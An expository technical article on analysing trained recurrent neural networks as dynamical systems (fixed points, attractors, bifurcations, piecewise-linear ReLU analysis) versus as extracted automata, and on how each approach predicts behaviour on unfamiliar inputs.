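# Trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and what this predicts about unfamiliar inputs

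## Recurrent networks, two ways to describe them, and inputs unlike the training data

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers build such networks to process text and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them on memory and timing tasks as stand-ins for circuits in the brain. Two equations cover nearly all of those that run in discrete steps. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, write them as

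h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(h(t))

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) the hidden state and y(t) the output. F is the update map, the function that turns the current hidden state and input into the next hidden state, and G reads the output off the hidden state. Training adjusts the numbers inside F and G, and afterwards they stay as they are.

In the simplest design, F is a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinear function f, which acts on each unit separately:

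h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

W and U are matrices of trained weights and b is a vector of trained constants. Designers usually choose f to be the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks of this kind can be tiny. One model in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of small trained networks, has 16 hidden units and 432 trained numbers, and is trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Recurrent language models such as Mamba-2 are far bigger and compute some of their matrices from each input, but they still use one trained rule to update their state.

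These equations don't depend on the length of the sequence. The network applies the same F at every step, so it can run past the length it was trained on, or take an input that never appeared in training, and still produce a next state. The output may not be good, however. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) point out that the performance of recurrent models sometimes drops considerably beyond the training length. They attribute this to training exposing a model to only some of the hidden states that long sequences eventually produce, so that the model fits those states and does badly on the rest. F is defined at the other states too, but its values there were never checked during training.

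Researchers use two kinds of description to predict how a trained recurrent network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. A dynamical description treats the hidden state as a point moving through a continuous space, and characterises the places where it settles, circles or slows down. A program description treats the network as a discrete procedure, usually a small machine that steps between a few states, or an algorithm that one could write as code.

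### A network with one hidden unit

Both descriptions fit into an example small enough to check on a pocket calculator. Let the hidden state be a single number and the update map

h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t) + x(t)).

Suppose the input is usually 0, with an occasional one-step pulse of +3 or −3, and the task is to remember the sign of the last pulse.

At zero input, the update map has three fixed points, which are values of h that it leaves unchanged: 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96. From any positive starting value, the state moves to +0.96. This makes +0.96 an attractor (a state to which nearby states converge), and the positive numbers are its basin of attraction (all the states that end up there). The negative numbers are the basin of −0.96. A state of exactly 0 stays at 0, but after even the slightest deviation it moves to one of the two attractors.

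The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update map, describes how small deviations grow or shrink in one step. With one unit it is a single number. At h = 0 it equals 2, so a deviation doubles, and at h = ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so a deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size. In a larger network, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian describe this change along different directions. Deviations grow in directions where the eigenvalue is above one in absolute value and shrink where it is below one. A fixed point with both kinds of direction is called a saddle.

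If the input is held at a constant negative value instead of zero, the two upper fixed points change. As that value falls, the upper attractor moves down and the unstable point moves up, until they meet and vanish at an input of about −0.53. A qualitative change like this in the attractors is called a bifurcation. In reverse, this one is the saddle-node bifurcation. Tino, Horne and Giles found, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, that this is the most typical way for a new fixed point to appear in networks with two recurrent units.

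If the weight is −2 instead of 2 and there is no input, the state settles into alternating between +0.96 and −0.96, and nearby states converge to the same cycle. This is the simplest discrete-time version of a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the network keeps repeating. Without the tanh and with a weight of 1, every value of h is a fixed point at zero input, so the network can store a graded quantity. In a larger space, a continuous line of fixed points that attracts the states around it is called a line attractor. If the weight is 0.999 instead of 1, only zero is a fixed point, but every other value shrinks by only 0.1% per step. These states are called slow points, and over a short delay they are hard to distinguish from fixed points.

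The same geometry appears in networks that nobody could analyze by hand. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to remember three independent bits, then searched numerically for its fixed points. They found eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, with saddles on the routes between them.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol. The automaton for the one-unit network has two states, HIGH and LOW. The symbol +3 leads to HIGH from either state, −3 leads to LOW, and 0 leaves the state unchanged. Because h always lies between −1 and 1, a pulse of +3 or −3 outweighs whatever value the network was holding. The table therefore gives the right sign for every sequence of these three symbols, of any length, and can be used without knowing the network's weights.

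The table has no column for a weak pulse of −1 arriving while the state is HIGH. The update map shows that such a pulse leaves the memory intact if it lasts one or two steps, but flips it at three. A pulse of −0.5 never flips the memory, however long it lasts, because the upper attractor still exists at that input. One could add columns and intermediate states to the automaton, but the entries would have to come from the update map or from running the network.

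### What is in dispute

The two descriptions overlap, because a recurrent network is itself a state machine under the definition used by Tino and colleagues. They define a state machine as a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a next-state function, an output function and a starting state, and they allow the set of states to be uncountable. Two hidden states of a network are equivalent if every sequence of future inputs produces the same outputs from both. Where a network mimics an automaton exactly, merging the equivalent states gives back the automaton. Tino and colleagues also analysed such networks as dynamical systems, one for each input symbol, and asked when a loop in the automaton (a transition that leaves the state unchanged) corresponds to an attracting fixed point. The state HIGH has such a loop under the symbol 0.

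In this subject, "continuous" means that the possible states form a continuum, and it does not imply continuous time. Sussillo and Barak write their networks as differential equations, but most trained networks move in discrete steps through a space that is treated as continuous.

Strictly, even that space is finite, because a computer stores each hidden unit in a fixed number of bits. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, note that m units of k bits each have exactly 2^(mk) possible hidden states, so one can write down an automaton with one state for each. They prove that simple ReLU networks of finite precision recognise exactly the sets of strings that finite automata recognise. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, give the same count of states for fixed-precision recurrent networks in general. For 100 units of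 32 bits, the count is 2^3200, a number with 964 digits.

So a program description is always available, but a table of that size is unhelpful because it only restates the network at far greater length. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it, and that a full list of a network's matrices, though exact, is generally not informative in that sense. It also claims that we should not expect generic parameter settings of large networks to have succinct algorithmic descriptions at all. Trained settings are not generic, so this claim does not settle whether they have such descriptions. Anyone defending the program description of a trained network therefore has to show that some automaton or algorithm vastly smaller than the table describes it.

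Theorems about unlimited precision do just as little to settle the dispute over how trained networks behave. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that simple recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a general-purpose computer. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that the proof assumes infinite precision and unlimited extra time steps, which networks generally lack in practice. Constructions of this sort also choose the weights by hand, so they show only what some network could do.

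The literature has been divided on that question since the 1990s. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) gives the usual case for describing networks as programs, which is that we can interpret a black-box network by extracting a simpler-to-understand discrete model, such as a finite-state machine, that captures its behaviour. The model need not be a finite table. In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers found one unit that holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest input, and another that holds the amount by which the latest input raised that maximum. Both treat negative numbers as zero. This description resembles two lines of code, although the variables are real numbers.

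Kolen's *Fool's Gold* states the opposite view most sharply. Extraction methods divide the state space into regions and treat each region as a state, but in some networks two nearly identical hidden states move apart exponentially and eventually produce different outputs on the same inputs. However finely the space is divided, such hidden states do not count as a single automaton state, so the extracted machine is an illusion. Kolen concluded that understanding how recurrent networks behave requires treating them as dynamical systems, of which automata are the special case with discrete time and discrete states. He made an exception for engineers who want only the automaton and discard the network after extracting it.

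Kolen's argument applies only where the dynamics pull neighbouring states apart, and the one-unit network above pulls them together. Wiles, Blair and Bodén take a middle position in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. They argue that a recurrent network can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of its state space, but that networks can also learn languages no finite automaton can process, and can generalise in ways that finite automata don't describe. Tino and colleagues report that one can extract the correct automaton even from some networks that behave correctly on short strings and poorly on long ones. The automaton then describes the task correctly but doesn't predict the network's errors on long strings.

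### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. The term covers several quite different situations, and a description of the network may work in one and fail in another.

Some inputs are new only in duration. The network may have to read a longer sequence, hold a memory through a longer delay, or spend extra iterations on a problem that it has already read in full. The update map at each step is familiar from training, so the outcome depends on where applying it repeatedly leads. Correct behaviour on sequences longer than any seen in training is called length generalization. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu define this precisely for language models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A model meets their criterion if, after perplexity reaches its lowest value within the training length, it never rises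 above that value at any later position. The two descriptions can disagree about delays. In an automaton, waiting is a loop, so a delay of a thousand steps affects the memory no more than a delay of ten. In a dynamical description, the effect depends on whether the memory sits at an attractor or at a slow point. If it sits at a slow point, the drift rate gives a time by which the memory should fail.

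Stronger or weaker signals work differently, because holding the input at a new constant value gives the network a new update map, which may have different attractors. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports tests with task parameters, such as delay and amplitude, raised beyond the trained range. One network, trained to compare two stimuli across a delay, had internal oscillations that did not appear in its output within the training range. At larger amplitudes and delays, the output oscillated too.

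Changing a control parameter is like changing signal strength in this respect. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified. Setting that input beyond the trained range calls for a regime the network has never produced. The same issue arises when a network trained to imitate a physical system under some conditions has to imitate it under others, where the real system may behave qualitatively differently.

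Then there are structurally new problems, in which every symbol is familiar and the arrangement is not. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a clean case with strings of brackets. In their training data each string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or merely by counting. A string such as ")(" separates the two rules, and training contained nothing like it. (Their main experiments used Transformers, which are not recurrent, but the ambiguity lies in the data and would face any learner.)

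### What would count as a better prediction

Either description can explain almost any result after the fact. If a memory fails at step 400, one can say that it must have been a slow point, or that the automaton must have had an extra state. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that such claims could anticipate failures before they appear in behaviour. A forecast from either description therefore has to be made before the test and be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The stored value will be lost after about 400 steps" is specific enough, while "performance will degrade on long inputs" is too vague.

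Li and colleagues followed this order in their bracket experiments. They trained 270 models, looked at the models' internal attention patterns on familiar strings only, and used those patterns to predict which rule each model would apply to unfamiliar strings. They had considerable success, but when they disabled patterns that predicted the nesting rule, they found that some had been working against it. A description can therefore predict what a model will do without correctly explaining what causes it.

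A forecast also needs to beat a baseline. The simplest baseline is to assume that the network will keep doing its task correctly. On inputs where it does, a correct forecast is little evidence for either description. A stronger baseline is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs of the new kind and counting the errors. ARC compares the mean squared error of an estimate derived from a network's structure with the error that sampling achieves for the same amount of computation. To rule out luck, it averages over many networks or over noisy copies of one. For a network with ten parameters, a handful of operations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate. For the 432-parameter network, ARC has no method that matches sampling, and says that finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

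ARC's figures concern familiar inputs, but the same comparison applies to unfamiliar ones. It is a hard test for analysis, because running a small network for longer takes very little compute. If a minute of simulation would show what an analysis takes a month to forecast, the analysis needs some other justification. It might have one where failures are too rare for sampling to catch, or where nobody can yet generate the inputs in question. Also, no finite number of runs can establish a claim about every length, such as the one the two-state table supports for pulses of 3.

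## Finding fixed points and predicting from them

A graph shows the fixed points of a network with one hidden unit. With a thousand units, finding them means solving a thousand coupled nonlinear equations, which nobody can do by hand. Running the network until it settles finds attractors, but Sussillo and Barak point out that it won't find saddles. Running the dynamics backwards won't find them either, because the state leaves a saddle in both cases. Saddles matter because they often lie on the boundaries between basins, and those boundaries determine what a weak or unusual input does to a stored memory. Sussillo and Barak therefore search directly for states where the network hardly moves.

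### The search

For a hidden state h and an input x held constant, define

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

The vector F(h, x) − h is the step the network would take from h, so q is half the squared length of that step. It is zero at every fixed point, whether or not the point is attracting, and positive everywhere else. An ordinary optimisation routine can reduce q by adjusting h while keeping the trained weights fixed. Sussillo and Barak write their networks as differential equations, so they use the velocity in place of the step.

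1. Run the trained network on its task, record the hidden states it passes through, and pick some hundreds or thousands of them as starting states.
2. Choose the input to hold. If the task has brief pulses separated by silence, hold zero. If it has a constant input, hold that.
3. Minimise q from each starting state. Keep the end states where q is zero to within numerical tolerance (fixed points) and those where it is merely small (slow points), and merge duplicates.
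4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Place the network slightly to either side of each saddle, let it run, and note which attractors it reaches. This joins the local pictures into a map of the whole region.

Researchers must choose how small q has to be for a point to count as fixed. Sussillo and Barak set the tolerance at 10⁻³⁰ for one network, and for another they accepted slow points with q as high as 10⁻⁴. Slow points are worth keeping because a state that drifts negligibly over the duration of a task serves as well as a fixed point. The linear approximation can also hold near a slow point, provided that the linear term outweighs both the small step the network still takes at that point and the curvature terms.

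Sometimes the routine stops at a local minimum where q is above zero. Such a point can be a ghost, Sussillo and Barak's term for the remnant of two fixed points that have just merged and disappeared. Trajectories still funnel past it and slow down there.

### From eigenvalues to rates

Close to a fixed point, a small deviation d becomes Jd after one step and Jᵏd after k steps, where J is the Jacobian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the deviation by λᵏ. It is easier to think in time constants:

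τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

This is the number of steps in which the deviation shrinks or grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the deviation also rotates as it shrinks or grows. A pair at angle θ in the complex plane produces one full turn every 2π/θ steps.

Each fixed point gives numerical predictions of how fast the network recovers from a disturbance, which disturbances it amplifies, how long it retains information, and at what frequency it oscillates. These predictions hold only near the fixed point and only for the input held constant during the search.

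### The one-unit memory under weak pulses

The one-unit memory, h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t) + x(t)), rests at about +0.958 or −0.958 between its input pulses of +3 and −3. The eigenvalue at both values is 0.17, which gives a time constant of about half a step, so the memory recovers from small disturbances almost at once.

Now suppose the state is at 0.958 and we apply a negative input weaker than any used in training, hold it for a while and then remove it. The middle column below comes from repeating the fixed-point search with each new input held, and the last column comes from running the map.

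| Held input | Upper fixed point | Steps needed to flip the memory |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.87 | never flips |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | never flips |
| −0.55 | none | 26 |
| −0.6 | none | 12 |
| −1 | none | 3 |

A constant input of −1 moves the state from 0.958 to 0.72, 0.42 and then −0.16 over three steps. If the input ends after two steps, the state is still in the basin of the upper attractor and climbs back to it. If the input ends after three, the state has crossed zero and falls to −0.958.

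At −0.4 the upper fixed point has moved to 0.87 but still exists. The update map increases with h, so a state that starts above 0.87 can't pass below it in any number of steps. This justifies the word "never", which a simulation of any length could not do.

At an input of −0.6, past the bifurcation at about −0.533, the upper fixed point is gone, but q still has a local minimum near h = 0.74, where the state moves by only 0.034 per step. The flip takes 12 steps because of this slow region, called a ghost. An input of −0.55 is about a quarter as far past the bifurcation, and the flip takes roughly twice as long. This agrees with the standard result that the time spent near a ghost grows as one over the square root of the distance past the bifurcation.

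The two-state automaton has no entry for any of these inputs. Rounding each weak input to the nearest trained symbol gives 0 in all five rows, so the automaton would predict that the memory always survives, which is wrong in three of them. Reading every negative input as −3 instead would predict a flip at the first step, which is wrong in all five. A better rule needs the threshold of −0.533 and the delays, neither of which can be inferred from the trained pulses.

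### Three bits and fifty-one sine waves

The three-bit memory of Sussillo and Barak works the same way but is too large to graph. They started the search from 600 states, taken from trajectories that covered all the transitions between memories, and held the input at zero. They found the eight attractors and 18 other fixed points. Two of the 18 had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. States from a large region approach such a saddle, then leave along a single line toward one of two attractors.

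They then checked whether the network uses these saddles. Training had used pulses of size 1, so they took one transition and varied the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until at some size it crossed over and settled in the other memory. The saddle separates the two memories, as zero does in the one-unit network, so we can use it to predict a sharp threshold among pulse sizes that were not used in training. There was sometimes more than one saddle between the same two attractors, although nobody had designed the network that way.

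The sine-wave generator was a harder test, because an oscillating network stays well away from any fixed point. Its trained frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. For each of the 51 constant inputs, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The unstable directions formed a rotating pair, and the rotation frequency calculated from their eigenvalues very closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce. The linear approximation held even on the trajectories, where the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one.

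This is good evidence that one can calculate a network's frequency without running it. The calculation doesn't give the amplitude, because a linear system with unstable eigenvalues would spiral outward forever, whereas the network's nonlinearity limits the size of the oscillation. The comparison covers only the 51 trained inputs. The same calculation would give a frequency for an untrained input, but a good match inside the trained range doesn't show that the prediction would be right outside it.

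Sussillo and Barak also tried replacing a network entirely with linear systems. This third network, with 100 units, received pulses of random size between −1 and 1 and had to output the average of the last two. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that stored both values. Sussillo and Barak then built a linear system for each of 2,000 slow points and at every moment applied the one nearest to the current state. This patchwork passed the newest pulse into memory with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and moved the previous pulse into the second slot with a mean squared error of 0.074, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.27. The network's own error on its task was around one ten-millionth. The linear systems therefore reproduced the mechanism recognisably, but much less precisely than the network.

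### Accumulating evidence

Many tasks require a running total, which a few separate attractors can't store. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied one such task in monkeys and in a trained network. The monkeys saw a cloud of coloured, moving dots and had to report its prevailing direction or colour, depending on a cue. Contrary to their expectation, the researchers found no sign in the recordings that the brain filtered out the irrelevant signal before it reached the circuit that adds up evidence. A network trained on the same task also worked without such a filter.

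Linearising the network near its slow points explained how. In each context the network had an approximate line attractor, and the state's position along the line stored the accumulated evidence. Both signals pushed the state off the line, and it then relaxed back. Where it landed depended on how far the push pointed along what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, which is the Jacobian's left eigenvector for the slowest direction. The cue changed the selection vector, so that in the colour context a push from motion decayed without moving the state along the line. The network's output was essentially the accumulated relevant signal, within bounds.

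The same structure appears in networks trained on text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. For each kind, they found about 500 approximate fixed points at zero input. In the network they describe in most detail, trained on Yelp reviews, the points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Nearly all the other networks had much the same arrangement.

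Their linear analysis gives an explicit formula for the effect of a single word. If a word with input vector x comes k tokens before the end of the review, its contribution to the final hidden state is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Bx)

Here B is the matrix of derivatives of the update map with respect to the input, and the sum runs over the eigenvalues λₐ of the Jacobian, which have left eigenvectors ℓₐ and right eigenvectors rₐ. The factor in brackets measures how much the word contributes along each direction rₐ, and λₐᵏ measures how much of that contribution remains after k steps. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. By this formula, about 84% of the first word's contribution along the slowest direction remains at the end of an average review of about 175 words, and about 5% remains at the end of a 3,000-token review.

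The formula works less well as a substitute for the network. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point was off by around 10% over one step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the original, so linearity alone doesn't explain the poor classification.

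Adding up positive and negative words also ignores their order, as does a classifier that only counts words. That classifier scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the network, and it beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB film reviews. The fixed points therefore explain most of the behaviour, but not whatever the Yelp network does with phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) partly addressed this with an artificial task, in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor. It also had directions in which activity decayed faster, and this decay corresponded to the short-lived effects of the two words.

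### Two uses from 2026

The procedure has changed little since. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied it to small networks that sort spoken requests into seven intents, such as playing music or asking for the weather. They held the input at zero and started the search for fixed points from more than 25,000 states taken from test sentences. The hidden states at the ends of sentences formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, but the four networks for which they list fixed points had only three to five attractors. One network with 16 hidden units had three attractors, three saddles with one unstable direction and one saddle with more than one.

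In ordinary use this mismatch is harmless, because the network gives its answer as soon as the sentence ends. But if a long stretch of zero input followed each sentence, a case unfamiliar to the network, the seven clusters would have only three attractors to go to, so the network should start to confuse some intents. A few runs of the network would be enough to test this prediction, which assumes that the search found every attractor.

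Neuroscientists also use the search on networks fitted to recorded activity when they cannot examine the circuit directly. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on simulated recordings from a network whose fixed points were known. The network had performed a memory task with four periods, and the arrangement of its fixed points differed between periods. The slow points of the fitted networks closely matched the originals in shape. This is evidence that the method can recover dynamics from activity alone, at least when the activity comes from a recurrent network.

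### What the search can miss

The most obvious weakness is the choice of starting states, which researchers usually take from familiar trajectories because the task uses those states. In the one-unit memory, for example, a pulse of +3 or −3 leaves the state more than 0.76 from zero, and it stays at least that far away until the next pulse moves it across. Descending q from any such state leads to one of the two attractors. Only starting states within 0.44 of zero lead to the unstable point at 0. A search that starts only from familiar states would therefore find the two attractors but miss the boundary between them, which determines the attractor the state reaches after a weak pulse.

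The search can also miss whole attractors. An unusual input may push the state into a region that no training sequence reached, and that region may contain an attractor that none of the search's starting states led to. Adding random starting states helps, but they can't cover the space. With 100 hidden units and only ten values for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to try. Failing to find a fixed point is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

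The search also misses attractors that aren't fixed points. With a weight of −2, the one-unit network ends up alternating between two values from almost every starting state. Its only fixed point is the unstable one at 0, so the search finds no attractor. Finding the cycle requires searching for fixed points of the map applied twice.

The fixed points also depend on the input that is held constant. In the context task the cue is constant, so researchers can repeat the analysis for each cue, as *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* does by locating a slow point in each context. In text, however, the input changes at every token. Maheswaranathan and colleagues held it at zero, which was very close to the average word vector, and got the same results when they used the average itself.

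However, the fixed points at the average input don't always predict how a network responds to a varying input. The one-unit memory keeps its state under a constant input of −0.5, but an input that alternates between −1 and 0, which has the same average, flips it on the 17th pulse. The map is curved, so the pushes and the recoveries don't cancel.

Finally, a network may finish its computation before its state settles near a fixed point. Take a linear system with two units, in which the first unit's next value is 0.5 times its current value plus 10 times the second unit's, and the second unit's value halves at each step. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but not every disturbance halves at each step. A disturbance of 1 in the second unit becomes 10 in the first after one step, is still 10 after two, and only then begins to fade. The eigenvalues alone don't reveal this growth, and an output taken within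 those steps depends on it.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing the context task and found two mechanisms that explained the recordings equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with context and relied on this kind of temporary amplification. In the other, context subtly changed the inputs. A good fit to familiar activity therefore did not show which mechanism the brain used, and the two may predict different responses when the inputs change.

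### Networks that switch at random

All but the first of these difficulties arise in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025). A hidden Markov model has a few discrete states, jumps between them at random and, in each state, emits symbols with fixed probabilities. The simplest model in the study has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emits the first symbol 99% of the time, the other emits the third symbol 99% of the time, and both emit the second symbol otherwise. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of this and several larger models, with random noise as the only input. The target was therefore a discrete program, and the networks matched its statistics well.

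Without input, the trained networks always collapsed to a single fixed point, although one might expect a separate attractor for each state, with noise occasionally knocking the network from one basin into another. With noise, they circulated on closed orbits, moving slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. Torre and colleagues conclude that linearising around the fixed point offers limited insight here, because convergence to it doesn't explain the orbits.

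The average input failed above for the same reason. The noise averages zero, but holding the input at zero doesn't reproduce its effect, because these networks use ReLU units, which cut off negative values. If a unit's total input is noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.4, while a steady input of zero gives an output of 0. The noise therefore pushes the network in a consistent direction. Torre and colleagues found that the first-order effects of the noise cancel out, and that the second-order effects, which grow with its variance, sustain the orbits.

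They therefore replaced the search with many short runs under noise. From each location they measured how long the network took to change its most likely output. In the slow regions this took more than eight steps, and nearly all directions were stable. Each slow region led to a zone with a few unstable directions, where the right noise could push the network through. The network then moved almost deterministically to the next slow region. The researchers still found Jacobians useful, but computed them at ordinary states along the network's path.

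For the two-state model, they traced the tipping to six units, three for each direction of travel. Silencing these units kept the network trapped in its current slow region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one.

The hidden Markov model is the much shorter description of these networks, and it gives the right output statistics under the noise used in training, but it has no term for the strength of that noise. When Torre and colleagues varied the noise variance from 0.1 to 4, the radius of the orbits grew in proportion, and without noise the switching stopped. The single fixed point correctly predicts the behavior without noise, because they found it with the input held at zero.

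## Exact analysis of networks with piecewise-linear units

The linear approximations used so far are accurate near one state and get worse as the network moves away from it. A network of ReLU units, however, behaves exactly like a linear system until some unit's total input changes sign. This is because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so its graph consists of two straight lines.

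Take the simple network h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t) + b), and call a unit active if its total input is positive. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other unit. Then

h(t+1) = D (W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

For a given input, states with the same D form one region of the state space, and flat borders separate it from its neighbours. The Jacobian is DW everywhere in the region, so its eigenvalues give exact rates while the state stays inside. Each of the M units is either active or not, so there are at most 2^M regions.

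### Solving for fixed points and cycles

Within one region, the condition for a fixed point is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly instead of approaching a solution by gradual minimisation. The equations hold only inside that region, so we must check where the solution lies. If it lies in the region whose D was used to compute it, it is a fixed point of the network. If it lies elsewhere, the region whose D was used contains no fixed point, and *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) calls the solution virtual.

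Cycles can be found the same way. A cycle of k steps passes through k regions, and applying their k linear maps in order gives another linear map. One can therefore guess the k regions, solve for a state that returns to itself after k steps, and check that each state on the cycle lies in the region guessed for it.

Eisenmann and colleagues study a close relative of the simple network, in which the ReLU acts before the weights and each unit also has a direct connection to itself. Here is an example with one unit:

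z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) − 2 ReLU(z(t)) + 1

For negative z this is 0.5z + 1, and for positive z it is −1.5z + 1. The negative side gives a fixed point at z = 2, which is positive and therefore virtual. The positive side gives a fixed point at z = 0.4, which has the correct sign but is unstable because the slope is −1.5. If there is a cycle with one state on each side, its positive state must satisfy z = 0.5(−1.5z + 1) + 1. This gives states of about 0.857 and −0.286, which have the required signs. A small deviation changes by a factor of −0.75 per round trip, so the cycle is an attractor, which the numerical fixed-point search would have missed.

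The same algebra applies to inputs that were absent from training. A constant input s changes the final 1 to 1 + s. As long as 1 + s is positive, the cycle keeps its shape and its size is proportional to 1 + s, so at s = −0.9 the state still alternates, between 0.086 and −0.029. Below s = −1, the fixed point on the negative side passes the check and attracts the state, so the alternation stops. At s = −1.2, for example, the state settles at −0.4. Eisenmann and colleagues call this kind of change a border-collision bifurcation, because it happens when a fixed point or a cycle meets a border between regions.

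ReLU networks can also fail in a way that tanh networks can't, because their states are unbounded. As an eigenvalue approaches 1, a fixed point can move off to infinity. Eisenmann and colleagues observed this while training a network to imitate the voltage of a rodent's neuron. The simulated voltage resembled the recording shortly before the bifurcation, but diverged to minus infinity around the bifurcation.

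### Searching without trying every region

With 16 units there are at most 2^16 = 65,536 regions, and a laptop can check each of them for a fixed point. But a cycle of ten steps could be in any of the 65,536 regions at each step, which gives 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48. Checking them all at a billion per second would take over 10^31 years.

Eisenmann and colleagues therefore search selectively, with an algorithm they call SCYFI. It repeats the following steps for each cycle length k, starting with k = 1 for fixed points.

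1. Choose k regions at random.
2. Solve the linear equations for a cycle through those regions.
3. Note the region in which each solved state actually lies.
4. If these match the chosen regions, and the cycle isn't one already on the list, record it and start again from step 1.
5. If they don't match, take the regions from step 3 as the next guess and return to step 2. After a set number of failures, start again from step 1.

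In the one-unit example, a search for fixed points that starts on the negative side gives z = 2. That value is positive, so the search moves to the positive side. There it gives z = 0.4, which is a valid fixed point because it is also positive.

The search is fast because the fifth step uses a wrong answer to choose the next guess. In networks with two units, the number of combinations that SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length, while the number for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around one known fixed point. The growth in search effort with network size depended on the eigenvalues, but it was polynomial or slower in the cases they consider reasonable. For the neuron model, which had 20 ReLU units and six state variables, they found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the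 neuron's spiking. An exhaustive search for this cycle would have involved up to 2^780 combinations.

Each cycle on the list is exact, apart from rounding, but the list may be incomplete. The only general guarantee is that enough random restarts will eventually begin in every combination of regions. For the fixed points of a 16-unit network, about 300,000 restarts give a 99% chance of beginning in any particular region, which is more work than checking all 65,536 regions. Stronger results hold under special conditions on the weights, but those conditions make every step bring any two states closer together. Such a network settles to the same attractor wherever it starts, so the results don't apply to networks that store memories. Eisenmann and colleagues say they can't yet fully explain why the algorithm works so well.

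An incomplete list can therefore omit an attractor. Eisenmann and colleagues give an example with two units in which a 2-cycle and a 3-cycle are both attractors, and the starting state determines which one the network settles into.

### Three networks from AlgZoo

So far the input has been constant. When it changes at every step, each step can have a different pattern of active units, and the analysis depends on the sequence of patterns. The AlgZoo collection, which ARC released in January 2026, is a good test of exact analysis in this setting because its networks are tiny and their weights are public.

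The networks considered here read n numbers and have to report the position of the second-largest. They start from h(0) = 0 and compute

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t))

scores = V h(n)

The network gives each position a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. None of the equations has a constant term b, or bias.

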